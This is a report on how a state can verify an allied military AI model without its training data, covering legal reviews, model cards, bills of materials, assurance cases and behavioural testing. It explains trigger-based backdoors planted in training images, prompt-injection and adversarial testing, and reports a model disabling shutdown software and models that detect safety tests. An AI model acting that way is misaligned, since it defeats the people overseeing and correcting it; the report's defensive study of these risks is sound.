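# Verifying the safety of an ally's military AI model without its training data

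## What the receiving state must check and what the supplying state keeps secret

A military AI model is a program that has learned from examples to do a task for armed forces, such as identifying a ship from its radar image. When one state (the supplying state) builds such a model and an ally (the receiving state) wants to field it, the ally has to judge whether the model is safe enough for its intended use. In this report, "supplying state" covers both the government and the developer. Specialists use "assurance" to mean confidence in a model's safety that is justified by an argument from evidence. Sovereign verification means that the receiving state reaches its own judgement, using evidence it can check itself.

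Much of that evidence is in material that supplying states guard closely, especially the training data, the examples the model learned from. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article published by the British technology trade association techUK, argues that the ability to verify a system matters more to sovereignty than where the system runs or who owns the computers. A state that cannot determine for itself how a system fails depends on the vendor to tell it. The article is an opinion piece about British policy in general, but the dependence it describes is even greater when the vendor is in another country.

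### Two example models

Suppose a navy patrols a narrow, crowded northern sea, and an ally offers it a ship-recognition model. The ally's developers trained the model on classified radar and infrared images that the ally's ships and aircraft collected over many years, each labeled with the vessel it shows. Watch officers on the navy's patrol ships would use the model to identify a contact as a frigate, a ferry or a trawler. The ally will hand over a working model but none of the images.

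The same ally also offers a language model for staff work. It summarises reports, drafts orders and answers questions about doctrine.

The ship-recognition model picks from a fixed list of answers, so anyone with labelled images can count its mistakes. The language model's summaries are harder to score, because a forty-page report has no single correct summary and two competent officers may disagree about whether the model left out something important. The language model also reads text written by outsiders, some of which an enemy may have written to mislead it. However, it was probably developed from a commercial product that many people outside the supplying state have used and tested, whereas nobody outside a small classified programme has seen the ship-recognition model.

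### How training turns data into weights

A model of either kind is a mathematical function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. For the ship-recognition model, write x for an image, y for the correct label and θ for all the weights together, so that f(x; θ) is the model's answer. A loss function L measures how far an answer falls from the label. Training looks for weights that make the average loss over all n examples small:

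minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ L( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

The computer starts with more or less random weights, nudges each one in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Developers train the language model in the same way, except that x is a stretch of text and y is the word or word fragment that comes next. They then train it further on examples of good answers.

The examples therefore determine what the model can learn. If no image shows a certain class of corvette, training does not adjust the weights to recognise it, and the model will probably assign that corvette to whichever known class it most resembles. The receiving state cannot recover the training examples from the finished weights, apart from fragments that the model may have memorised.

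A navy buying an ally's AI model would like to see the training data. It would first check how many images come from waters like its own, with ice, islands and heavy ferry traffic, and how many show the vessels of the neighbour it worries about. It would also look for labelling errors. If the ally's analysts mistook one class of patrol boat for another, the model learned their mistake, and a test labelled by the same analysts will score it as correct.

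Tampering is another reason. A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone with access to the data could add images of warships carrying an unusual reflector on the mast, label them as trawlers, and leave the rest of the data unchanged. The model would then learn to identify warships with that reflector as trawlers. An inspector with access to the data might find the planted images, but the data would not reveal a backdoor that someone added by altering the weights after training.

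The supplying state may not have had the right to use the data, or to pass on a model made from it. For example, a third country's intelligence service may have provided some of the images under conditions. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that AI depends on rights to the data and models behind it, which a procurement system designed for ships and tanks did not have to handle.

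Even full access to the training data would leave many questions about the model unanswered. No staff could read everything that went into a large language model. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), note that the size of the datasets and the opacity of the systems make harmful bias hard to find, even for a buyer who tries to scrutinise the design. Even if the navy knew every image in the collection, it would still have to test the model to learn how it behaves.

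### Four questions inside "is it safe?"

"Is it safe?" runs together at least four questions, and evidence that settles one of them may have no bearing on the others.

1. Does the model work in the receiving state's conditions?
2. When it fails, does it fail tolerably?
3. Has anyone tampered with it?
4. Is the model in the field the same one that the receiving state checked?

Whether the model works depends on the navy's own sensors, waters and opponents. A high score in the ally's trials, which used the ally's radar in the open ocean, is weak evidence that the model will work with a different radar among islands.

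Whether a model's failures are tolerable depends on which mistakes it makes and what people do next. Suppose the patrol ships meet 1,000 contacts in a month, of which 10 are warships. A model that recognises 95 per cent of the warships and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian vessels for warships is right about 98 per cent of the time. It also raises about 20 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones, so about two in three warnings are false. The ally could truthfully report the 98 per cent without telling the navy this. Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on whether a warning prompts an officer to pick up binoculars or makes a weapon track the contact. The equivalent risk with the staff model is a fluent summary containing an invented detail, which a tired reader is likely to pass on.

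Ordinary testing provides little evidence about tampering, because whoever plants a backdoor wants the model to do well on every input without the trigger. A model with a backdoor can still outperform all its competitors.

Finally, the receiving state must check that the model it uses is the one it tested. Developers retrain models and send updates, sometimes every few weeks, and each update changes the weights. If the navy spent six months testing version 3 and its ships run version 4, the test results are only indirect evidence about version 4. The problem is worse for the staff model if it runs on the supplying state's computers, because the receiving state might be unable to tell that the model had been replaced.

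### What each side hides

The supplying state has legitimate reasons to withhold the data. Images reveal how much detail the ally's sensors capture at different distances, and where its ships and aircraft were when they took them. The list of labels shows which foreign vessels the ally has on file and which it lacks. The weights are also sensitive because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model, and an enemy could privately test disguises against it until one worked. The training code contains the developer's commercial know-how.

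Test results are more sensitive than they look. In *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, written in a personal capacity, McClelland (2003), a British Army lawyer responsible for reviewing land equipment, points out that a weapon's performance data reveal the limits of a commander's reach, and therefore which operations are open to him. Likewise, a table of the vessels that a recognition model tends to miss would be very useful to the owners of those vessels.

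The receiving state also keeps secrets. It may not want to tell even an ally which missions it plans, and its sensor recordings are as revealing as the ally's. It has a further reason to protect its test set, the labelled examples it keeps for checking models. A developer who has seen the test set can tune the model to it, deliberately or by accident, and the score then no longer reliably shows how the model performs on other data.

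Each side's secrecy makes the other's task harder. The supplying state cannot vouch for the model's safety on a mission it knows nothing about, so even an honest assurance covers only its own use of the model or a use it has guessed.

### Levels of access

What the receiving state can check depends on the access the supplying state grants. Black-box access lets it only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. White-box access also lets it read and run the model's weights and architecture, which is the plan for how the weights combine.

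| Level | What the supplying state provides | What the receiving state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Descriptions, certificates, summaries of tests | Question the claims and look for gaps |
| Remote black-box access | A connection to a model on the supplier's computers | Send test inputs, which the supplier may be able to see |
| Local black-box access | The model in a sealed unit | Test it in private on its own sensor data |
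| White-box access | Weights and architecture | Take the model apart, look for signs of a backdoor, modify it |
| White-box access with development records | Also the training code and full test results | Trace how the developer built the model and repeat its tests where the inputs are available |
| Full access | Also the training data | Check coverage, labels and origins; in principle, train the model again |

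A ship at sea cannot rely on a connection to a foreign data centre, so the ship-recognition model would most likely arrive in a sealed unit. The staff model could arrive in a sealed unit or be used over such a connection. Arrangements between the levels are also possible, since cryptographic and hardware methods let a supplier prove a particular fact about a file without handing the file over.

A navy with a sealed unit and 5,000 well-labelled images of its own waters will learn more about how the model performs there than a navy with the weights and no images, so more access does not always bring a better answer. Weights help most with detecting tampering.

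### The legal duty to check

Treaty law requires many states to make their own check. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions, a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

The word "acquires" covers purchases. According to *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), a handbook from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the purchasing state must conduct its own review before it signs the contract. It cannot simply rely on the position of the vendor or manufacturer, "nor on another State's evaluation", and it should obtain all relevant information from the vendor first. The handbook is not binding, but Lawand bases the point on the ICRC's commentary to the Protocol and on the British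 military manual, and government experts from ten countries commented on drafts.

The rule has a practical basis, because a reviewer applies the treaties and customary rules that bind the reviewer's own state, and allies have not all signed the same treaties. The reviewer also assesses the weapon as it is expected to be used, and two navies may use the same equipment differently. McClelland adds that a weapon is "new" to the state that receives it even if another state has used it for years. An upgrade can make it new again if it changes what the weapon can do, but not if it only reduces the weapon's weight. Retraining a recognition model can change what it does, so a receiving state will have to decide which updates require a new review. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) discusses when to review AI tools that keep learning, using reviews of cyber weapons as a guide.

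It is less certain whether Article 36 covers both example models, because the Protocol does not define "means or method of warfare". McClelland, writing about military communications systems, proposed a test that still works reasonably well. A system needs a review if it analyses target data and produces a targeting solution, because it is then part of the targeting decision, but not if it only passes data on or displays it without altering its content. By that test, the ship-recognition model needs a review once its labels are used in a decision to fire. The staff model does not need one while it summarises fuel returns, but probably does if officers ask it to propose targets, so whether the same model needs a review can depend on how each headquarters uses it.

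Accounts also differ on how many states have this duty. According to the ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons*, the vast majority of states are party to the Protocol, while Goussac and Boulanin write that only a limited number must conduct reviews. The ratification record better supports the ICRC's description. Far fewer states conduct reviews, however. In 2006 Lawand could list only six that had made their review procedures available to the ICRC. One was the United States, which set up formal reviews in 1974 and has never ratified the Protocol. Lawand argues that the duty applies even to states that haven't ratified, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which weapons are illegal. Other lawyers doubt that customary law requires every state to conduct reviews.

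### How much evidence a review needs

Lawand's list of what a reviewer should examine includes a full technical description, the intended targets, and the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including its failure rates. The reviewing authority should also have the power to order tests. The list, written in 2006 with munitions in mind, does not mention training data. But a recognition model's failure rate depends on the waters and shipping where it is used, so the supplying state's figure meets the requirement only if it was measured in conditions like the receiving state's own.

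McClelland is more tolerant of missing information. He accepts that a state selling a weapon may withhold scientific reports for reasons of national security or intellectual property, and that the reports it does release will emphasize the weapon's strengths. He still considers the released reports a sufficient basis for a review, provided they address the legal criteria, and he expects a prudent buyer to test some of the manufacturer's claims.

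That confidence transfers poorly to machine learning. As Goussac and Boulanin explain, conventional hardware gives predictable outputs under given conditions, and engineers have spent decades refining the tests for it. Formal proofs of reliability are hard to apply to learned models, and trials and simulations give only a partial picture of how such models fail. A few dozen firings are strong evidence of how the next shell from the same production line will perform, but a few dozen correct labels are much weaker evidence of how a model will handle a vessel or sea state it has not encountered. McClelland's view that partial disclosure can be enough may hold for AI, but only where the receiving state does far more testing of its own than he had in mind.

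A legal review is also narrower than a safety assessment, since a model that can be used lawfully may still fail too often to be worth using. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, call such reviews essential but insufficient. They had already suggested in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* that AI may require changes to the usual review procedure.

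### Independent testing as policy

Policy commitments are broader than Article 36 because they also cover models that are not weapons and faults that are not illegal. Goussac and Boulanin compared nine sets of principles for military AI issued between 2019 and 2025, including those of NATO, the United States, Britain and Japan. Nearly all of them include reliability, safety and security. Goussac and Boulanin conclude from these principles and from the law that states "cannot simply accept supplier assurances" about reliability, fairness or predictability. A procurement authority needs either its own technical experts or access to trusted outside evaluators.

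This is a reading of what governments have promised, based on documents, interviews and a closed workshop. It does not measure how often supplier claims are false. It also concerns suppliers in general, most of them companies. The case for applying it to an allied government depends on Lawand's rule about other states' evaluations and on the fact that the ally tested the model for its own purposes.

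Some governments have begun to build the capacity for these checks. In November 2025, the British Ministry of Defence launched a pilot with the company Advai, called the AI Model Arena, to score models against the ministry's own benchmarks. A 2022 US Department of Defense plan called for standard contract clauses on independent testing, performance monitoring, and remedies when a system cannot meet the department's ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin consider the contract particularly important because it settles what the supplier must deliver and prove. The navy should therefore ask for a sealed unit, the weights or the failure rates by class of vessel before it signs, subject to whatever the ally's export-control law allows.

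## Documents from the supplier

An ally can send documents long before it agrees to ship a sealed unit, and documents may be all it ever sends. Four kinds are in common use, and the ally can write all of them without sharing its training data. A model card describes one model, a datasheet describes one dataset, and a bill of materials lists the parts of a system. An assurance case is a written argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it.

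### Model cards, system cards and datasheets

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2018 as a short, readable record of what a model is for and how well it works. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), a study for the Turing Institute's security research centre CETaS, describes the model-sharing site Hugging Face's template, which many companies use. The template has fields for the model's description, intended uses, limitations, biases, training settings, datasets and test results.

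A system card covers the other parts of the product as well as the model. This matters for the staff model, whose safety may depend on a separate filter that removes hidden instructions from incoming documents. But there is little agreement on what belongs in a system card, and OpenAI's card for GPT-4 was a long free-form text. Powell and Oswald object that readers of such texts are easily convinced by the evidence presented and have trouble noticing what is missing.

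A datasheet is the closest substitute for training data that a state cannot see. It records why someone collected the data, what the data contains, how they gathered and cleaned it, who labelled it and by what rules, and what uses its owner permits.

Here is how the ally might fill in a card and a datasheet for the ship-recognition model (the entries are invented):

| Field | What the ally can write | What it would probably withhold |
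|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Advice to a watch officer on the identity of surface contacts | Its own operational uses |
| Version | 3.0, with a hash of the weights file | Nothing |
| Vessel types | Warship, ferry, tanker, fishing vessel | The full list of foreign classes on file |
| Performance | Recognises 95 per cent of warships; 2 per cent false alarms | Rates by vessel class and distance |
| Conditions tested | Mostly open ocean, moderate seas | Places, dates and the limits of the sensor |
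| Data source | Naval radar and infrared images | Sensor resolution, ship and aircraft positions |
| Labelling | Two analysts per image; a third settles disagreements | The intelligence that confirmed the labels |
| Rights | The ally may release the model | Which third countries supplied images |

The entries the ally can release would be enough to rule out a plainly unsuitable model. For example, a navy that patrols among islands could see from the entry "Mostly open ocean" that the model may not suit its waters. But these entries are not enough to show that the model will recognise the neighbour's corvettes, because the details needed to judge that are in the right-hand column, which the ally cannot release.

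Less detailed answers could narrow the gap. The ally might state that 2 to 5 per cent of the images show sea ice, or confirm that it has at least 300 images of each class on a list the navy provides. But the list would show the ally which vessels worry the navy, and a "no" would tell the navy where the ally is short of images. Two states that already share intelligence on the same neighbour could probably accept these disclosures.

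Some entries are also easier to check than others. The navy can measure the false-alarm rate by running its own labelled images through a sealed unit, but it has no comparable way to check the supplier's claim that two analysts labelled every image.

### What suppliers would not disclose

Powell and Oswald interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia in 2023 and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. One government interviewee called data provenance, the record of where data came from, the "biggest issue" with AI from outside suppliers, and complained that existing cards don't explain how the developer protected the data against poisoning. Worries about copyright and intellectual property kept suppliers from being fully open about provenance, and trade secrecy made them reluctant to share other evidence.

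Interviewees also distrusted the fields that suppliers did complete. A card usually has no separate spaces for a claim and its evidence, so people can "just write down an opinion", as one interviewee put it. Suppliers tend to promote the product instead of setting out its limits. Some developers use software to fill in the card, and an official worried that nobody then considers what else the customer should know.

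The study proposed a stricter system card in six parts:

1. a summary for senior decision-makers;
2. the mission and its legal basis;
3. the supply chain, including the origin of data, hardware, computing power and earlier models;
4. performance and security;
5. ethical considerations;
6. staff training, monitoring and dates for updates and reviews.

Each field in the template has a space for evidence. In the performance part, the supplier must give results at different decision thresholds and explain its choice of performance measures. The customer completes the mission part alone, which would suit a navy that does not want to reveal its patrol plans. In the supply chain part, the supplier is asked for links to the full datasets "if possible".

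If a supplier refuses, Powell and Oswald suggest using the contract to require audits in which the supplier opens its intellectual property to inspectors in a protected setting. Failing that, the customer fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They leave open whether refusing to name the source of training data should be a red flag in defence. It probably shouldn't be when the data are an ally's classified images, because careful and careless allies would both refuse, and the refusal is therefore little evidence of the data's quality. The navy should still count the field as empty, however good its relations with the ally.

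The study concentrated on companies selling to British agencies, although its definition of a third party includes another national security agency. It recommended trials of the template on real systems but did not run any. The interviews explain why officials distrust suppliers' documents but do not measure how often a card is wrong.

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a CETaS follow-up based on 15 interviews in 2025, found that progress had been uneven. The intelligence agencies use model cards, standard question sets and ethics panels. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, stores its cards in a system called Bailo, where each card undergoes a technical review and a policy review. In defence, interviewees called assurance "nascent". Officials still complained that vendors were assessing their own systems. The ordinary model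 card, which the 2024 study had found inadequate, seems to have spread further than the more demanding template.

### Bills of materials

Software companies have for years used bills of materials, which list the components of a system. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, a system's owner can search the list to see whether the system includes that library. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

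Two machine-readable formats are in wide use. CycloneDX, maintained by the security foundation OWASP, treats a model as a component with a built-in model card and references to its datasets. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, has had separate profiles for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. Its dataset profile includes fields for size, collection process, known bias, confidentiality level and the sensor that gathered the data. The ally could record its radar in the sensor field or leave that field blank.

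In May 2026 the cyber-security agencies of all seven G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published minimum elements for such a list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the elements fall into seven clusters. CSO Online's *CISA's AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026) says they cover models, datasets, software components, providers and licences, and are neither exhaustive nor mandatory. Some jurisdictions may already require certain elements by law (G7, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) gives the EU AI Act as an example of parallel duties that will be legally binding. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not help a navy buying the ship-recognition model.

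Two months later, CISA, the American cyber-security agency, published a broader text, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), with partners from Canada, France, Germany, Japan and elsewhere. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* explains that this text replaces American guidance from 2021 and applies to all software, including AI. The text also advises organisations that buy software to request an SBOM. This does not oblige a defence ministry to supply one, but it gives the navy a fair argument in negotiations, since the ally's own cyber agency may have co-published this advice.

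### Does a complete list of parts establish safety?

A complete bill of materials arguably shows that a model is safe, because the receiving state can look up every part and confirm that none has a known fault.

The argument is a good one for recalls. Suppose the ally's developers started from a public image-recognition network, and a year later researchers discover poisoned photographs in the public collection used to train that network. A navy that holds bills of materials for all its models can find the affected ones that afternoon, without having to write to every supplier and wait.

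However, a recall only works once somebody has found the fault. Thousands of people may use a public photograph collection, but only the ally has seen the classified images listed as, say, "Maritime Set 7". If that set contains planted images, nobody outside the ally's programme is likely to find them, and if the ally finds them, the navy will know only if the ally chooses to tell it.

A list of parts is also little help in predicting how a model will behave. Training starts from random weights, so two models built from identical parts can make different mistakes. No entry in the list shows whether 20 false alarms a month are tolerable on a patrol ship.

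The entries in a bill of materials are the supplier's claims. If a developer forgets or hides a dataset, the list is slightly shorter but looks just as complete. A cryptographic commitment can tie an entry to one exact file, so that the ally cannot later swap in another undetected, but it does not show that the file is sound or that the list is complete. The navy should ask for a bill of materials because it makes recalls possible, but give it very little weight as evidence that the model is safe.

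### Assurance cases

A card or a list leaves the reader to work out what the facts add up to. An assurance case spells this out. Its author starts with a claim about a particular use, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. For the ship-recognition model, a simple case might look like this:

**Claim:** the model is safe enough to advise watch officers on contacts in the northern sea.

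- It recognises enough warships and raises few enough false alarms. *Evidence: the navy's trials of the sealed unit.*
- Officers catch its mistakes before acting on them. *Evidence: exercises with crews, and an order that no weapon may track a contact on the model's label alone.*
- Nobody planted images in the training data. *Evidence: the ally's records, which the navy cannot see.*
- The ships run the version that the navy tested. *Evidence: a check of the installed file against the tested one.*

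Without the training data, the navy has no evidence it can examine for the claim about planted images. The claims about performance and crews rest largely on the navy's own work. The navy could look for other evidence about tampering, or reduce the harm a backdoor could do by keeping an officer with binoculars in the loop.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops in a project called ExamAI, describes a way to keep part of an assurance case secret. The supplier, manufacturer and operator build one case together from modules, and the supplier hides the internal details of its own module to protect its intellectual property. For the navy, this would mean that the ally states its conclusion about the training data and the conditions under which that conclusion holds, but withholds the supporting records. The navy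 could check that the conditions match its own use, but it would have to take the conclusion on trust unless the ally let a cleared inspector read the hidden part.

Assurance cases have practical drawbacks as well. One difficulty raised in the ExamAI discussions is finding objective criteria for accepting a case, so that two auditors reach the same verdict on it. Writing and auditing a case takes expertise in safety engineering and data science. Powell and Oswald add that each case has its own structure, which makes suppliers hard to compare, and that developers find the work onerous. For a navy choosing among ten models, cards are better for drawing up a shortlist, and an assurance case is worth the effort for the one or two models it might buy.

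### What defence bodies ask for

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, requires every model built for real-world use to come with a description of its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have enough of this information. The directive requires the same confidence in AI from outside as in AI built in house. For a model from another country, a Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and the ministry requires a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance.

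The rule on data is the hardest for an ally to satisfy. The provenance of all data used to train and test a model, including data from third parties, "must be assured and documented", partly to show that no adversary planted anything in the data. The rule does not require British officials to assure the provenance themselves or to hold the documents. If Britain cannot see a model's training data, an officer might accept a signed summary from the ally's own inspectors.

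The directive is an "ideal end state", according to the covering note, and teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. If a supplier's evidence is inadequate, British teams may have to build extra assurance capabilities themselves, and if the uncertainty is too great they must not adopt the AI. In practice, much would depend on the judgement of one senior officer.

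Another clause requires a model trained on classified data to be classified at least as highly as the data, which helps explain why allies are reluctant to release weights. If the supplying state has a similar rule, giving the navy the weights may require nearly as much paperwork as giving it the images.

The ministry is still working out how to apply the directive. Its early internal guidance included a template model card and sets of assurance questions. Part 2, which contains the fuller guidance, was not public in July 2025, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, a page for a discussion tool made with the ministry's scientists. A foreign developer would have had to ask a British contact what it contained. The Defence AI Centre has since issued a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important indication of the evidence the ministry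 expects from suppliers. According to CSIS, the duty to keep monitoring models has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of carrying out the directive.

American guidance is organised more like an assurance case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written with the US Department of Defense in mind, starts from explicit claims about a system and collects evidence for each, from the provenance of the training data to cyber-security test reports. It also includes a phase for maintaining assurance after fielding. In November 2023, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office released a Responsible AI Toolkit, which guides staff and contractors through assessments at each stage of a product's life. Powell and Oswald recommended the toolkit as a model for Britain.

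The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) gives an example of a process with ten levels, from first idea to monitoring in service, each ending with a review. Developers number every version of the code, model and data from an early stage and record the versions on a card that stays with the project. Military customers sit on some of the early review panels. An ally buying the finished model has missed those reviews, but it could ask for the minutes. These might reveal problems that the developers noticed, whether or not they fixed them, and that a model card written for customers would probably omit.

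A common NATO standard could save each receiving state from writing its own list of demands. According to the British directive of November 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A certificate would show the navy that a model had met common requirements, but its value would depend on whether an assessor had examined the training data or only read the supplier's documents.

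### When two national models disagree

In May 2026, Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, was still calling for common standards for training and documenting AI models, and for the level of confidence at which a result is usable. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* reports that he told a conference in Denver about a hypothetical commander who receives contradictory reports from two allies. Each ally used a national AI model trained on its own images with its own labelling conventions. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, and on what basis.

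Good documents would resolve some of these contradictions immediately. If one country's analysts label any armed vessel under 60 metres a patrol boat and the other's call the larger of these vessels corvettes, the two reports may both describe the same ship correctly. A datasheet with the labelling rules would show the difference.

If the labels mean the same thing, the commander needs error rates. Suppose that model A reports a warship and model B reports a civilian vessel, in waters where 10 contacts in 1,000 are warships. Model A recognises 95 per cent of warships and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vessels for them. For model B, the figures are 90 per cent and 1 per cent. The odds that the contact is a warship are then:

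(10 / 990) × (0.95 / 0.02) × (0.10 / 0.99) ≈ 0.048

That is a probability of about 5 per cent. Based on Model A's report alone, it would have been about 32 per cent, so the second model's disagreement is very informative.

The commander can do this calculation only if both cards give both error rates and those rates hold in the waters where the contact appeared. The calculation also assumes that the models' errors are independent. If the two allies had trained their models on images they had exchanged, the models might make the same mistakes, and multiplying the figures would be invalid. The cards' entries on data sources could reveal the overlap, but those are the entries both allies are most likely to leave blank.

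## Tests of the model's behaviour

The commander with two contradictory reports needed error rates measured in the relevant waters. A navy that can run a model can measure those rates itself by comparing the model's answers with the truth, so black-box access is enough. The conclusions the navy can draw depend on which inputs it chooses and how many it has.

### Preparing the test

Testers first write down the conditions of use: which radar, waters and seasons, which vessels at what distances, and what an officer will do with the model's output. In 2024, after nearly two years of unofficial talks, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed on 22 practices for testing military AI. The first practice listed in CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) is to use test data gathered in conditions as close as possible to those of deployment.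 The list also includes looking for new hazards before a system moves to a new operational context, as the ship-recognition model would when it passed from one navy to another.

The navy then builds a test set from its own recordings and labels it without the ally's help, so the test does not repeat the ally's labelling mistakes. Ferries and most cargo ships broadcast their identity by radio, port logs confirm many arrivals, and a patrol boat can check the rest. Labelling errors limit what the test can measure. If 1 per cent of the vessels labelled civilian are really warships, even a perfect model will appear to raise false alarms on 1 per cent of civilian vessels.

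An ordinary month of 1,000 contacts contains only about 10 warships, so the navy has to collect more warship contacts from its archives and exercises. It measures the recognition rate on warships and the false-alarm rate on civilian vessels separately, then combines them using the real mix of traffic. If the model recognises 190 of 200 warships, its true recognition rate is probably between 91 and 98 per cent. If 20 of those warships are the neighbour's new corvettes and the model recognises 19 of them, its rate for corvettes could be from 75 to nearly 100 per cent.

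The staff model's summaries should be graded against a checklist rather than an answer key. For each document, two officers agree in advance on, say, 15 facts that a summary must contain. Graders then count omissions and inventions without knowing which model wrote the summary. If officers will ask the model for advice, the test should also include requests for advice. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* reports that off-the-shelf language models made inconsistent and often escalatory choices in crisis scenarios, and recommends testing with scenarios.

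### Keeping the test set private

Even if the developer hasn't tuned the model to the test, a model with an internet connection may look up the answers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge with help from a solution published online. This risk applies to a staff model with an internet connection but not to a sealed ship-recognition unit.

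Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones. (CAISSI is CAISI's new name.) Scale AI builds such tests and has an interest in recommending them, but CAISI's results, described below, give his advice some support.

Even a private test set becomes less useful each time it is used. If the staff model runs on the ally's computers, the ally can record every question. If the navy reports each score to the developers and they adjust the model, they gradually learn what is in the set. A navy with 5,000 images might therefore use 1,000 for exploration, keep 3,000 for the decision to buy and save 1,000 for the next version. A test set also reveals what its owner knows about other navies, which is another reason not to hand it over. If the ally will not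 release the model either, the two sides could run the test inside protected hardware.

### Pass marks and a check of the set-up

The navy should set its pass marks before the first run, or it will be tempted to adjust them to suit a model it already likes. It should apply each mark to the worst rate consistent with the results, not to the measured rate. If the limit for false alarms is 2 per cent, a model that raises ten false alarms among 1,000 civilian vessels passes, because its measured rate is 1 per cent and the 95 per cent upper bound is about 1.7 per cent. With ten among 500, the model would fail even though its measured rate is exactly 2 per cent, because the upper bound would be above the limit.

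A low score may also result from the testers' mistakes. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a language model from a Beijing developer, reports that the evaluators reproduced two of the developer's published scores to rule out errors in their set-up. They also used the developer's prompt for mathematics questions; without it, scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. To allow a similar check on the ship-recognition model, the ally could provide a few dozen releasable images and the answers that a correctly installed unit gives.

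### Harder conditions

An average score can hide a serious weakness. A model that recognises 97 per cent of warships in open water and 77 per cent in ice will score 95 per cent on a set in which one image in ten shows ice. Testers therefore report results separately for each condition. They also change one condition at a time, adding rain or reducing the resolution until the model starts to fail. Simulated images make these tests less expensive, but the CNAS list includes a plan for validating simulations. The navy can validate them by comparing some of the simulated images with real recordings.

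Small changes in wording or language can greatly change how a language model behaves. CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, politically sensitive questions in four languages. Its answers matched about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. A navy that tested the staff model in English but used it in its own language might therefore see quite different behaviour.

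Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes an even larger effect. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group, tested a DeepSeek model using only DeepSeek's public connection. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and Fangcun warned that this may have affected its results.

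### Deliberate attacks

An enemy will look for inputs that make the model fail, so testers should do the same. The navy can ask its own crews to try to fool the ship-recognition model with tarpaulins, false lights or radar reflectors. It can also run an automatic search, in which a program alters an image slightly, keeps the change if it lowers the model's confidence that the image shows a warship, and repeats this thousands of times. The search needs a unit that reports its confidence and doesn't limit the number of queries, and both requirements are worth putting in the contract.

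For the staff model, the main danger is an instruction hidden in an incoming document. CAISI tests for this in a simulated office by placing malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and recording whether the model carries them out. For each model and situation, its evaluators select the strongest of 31 public attacks on one set of examples, then measure its success on another, so that an attack that worked once by luck does not distort the result.

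None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. The evaluators then used a program that searches for attacks tailored to a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this search than other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models in the comparison. A perfect score against known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an opponent willing to develop new ones.

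### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

A watch officer who reads "warship, 90 per cent" will treat that contact differently from "warship, 60 per cent", so the navy must check that the percentages mean what they appear to mean. Of all the answers that a model gives with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent should be right. Testers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

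ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n is the number of answers and n_b the number in group b. If 800 answers have an average confidence of 95 per cent and 94 per cent of them are right, while another 200 have an average confidence of 70 per cent and half are right, the error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.048, or about 5 percentage points. The less confident answers contribute 0.04 of this, and they are the ones for which an officer most needs a reliable confidence figure.

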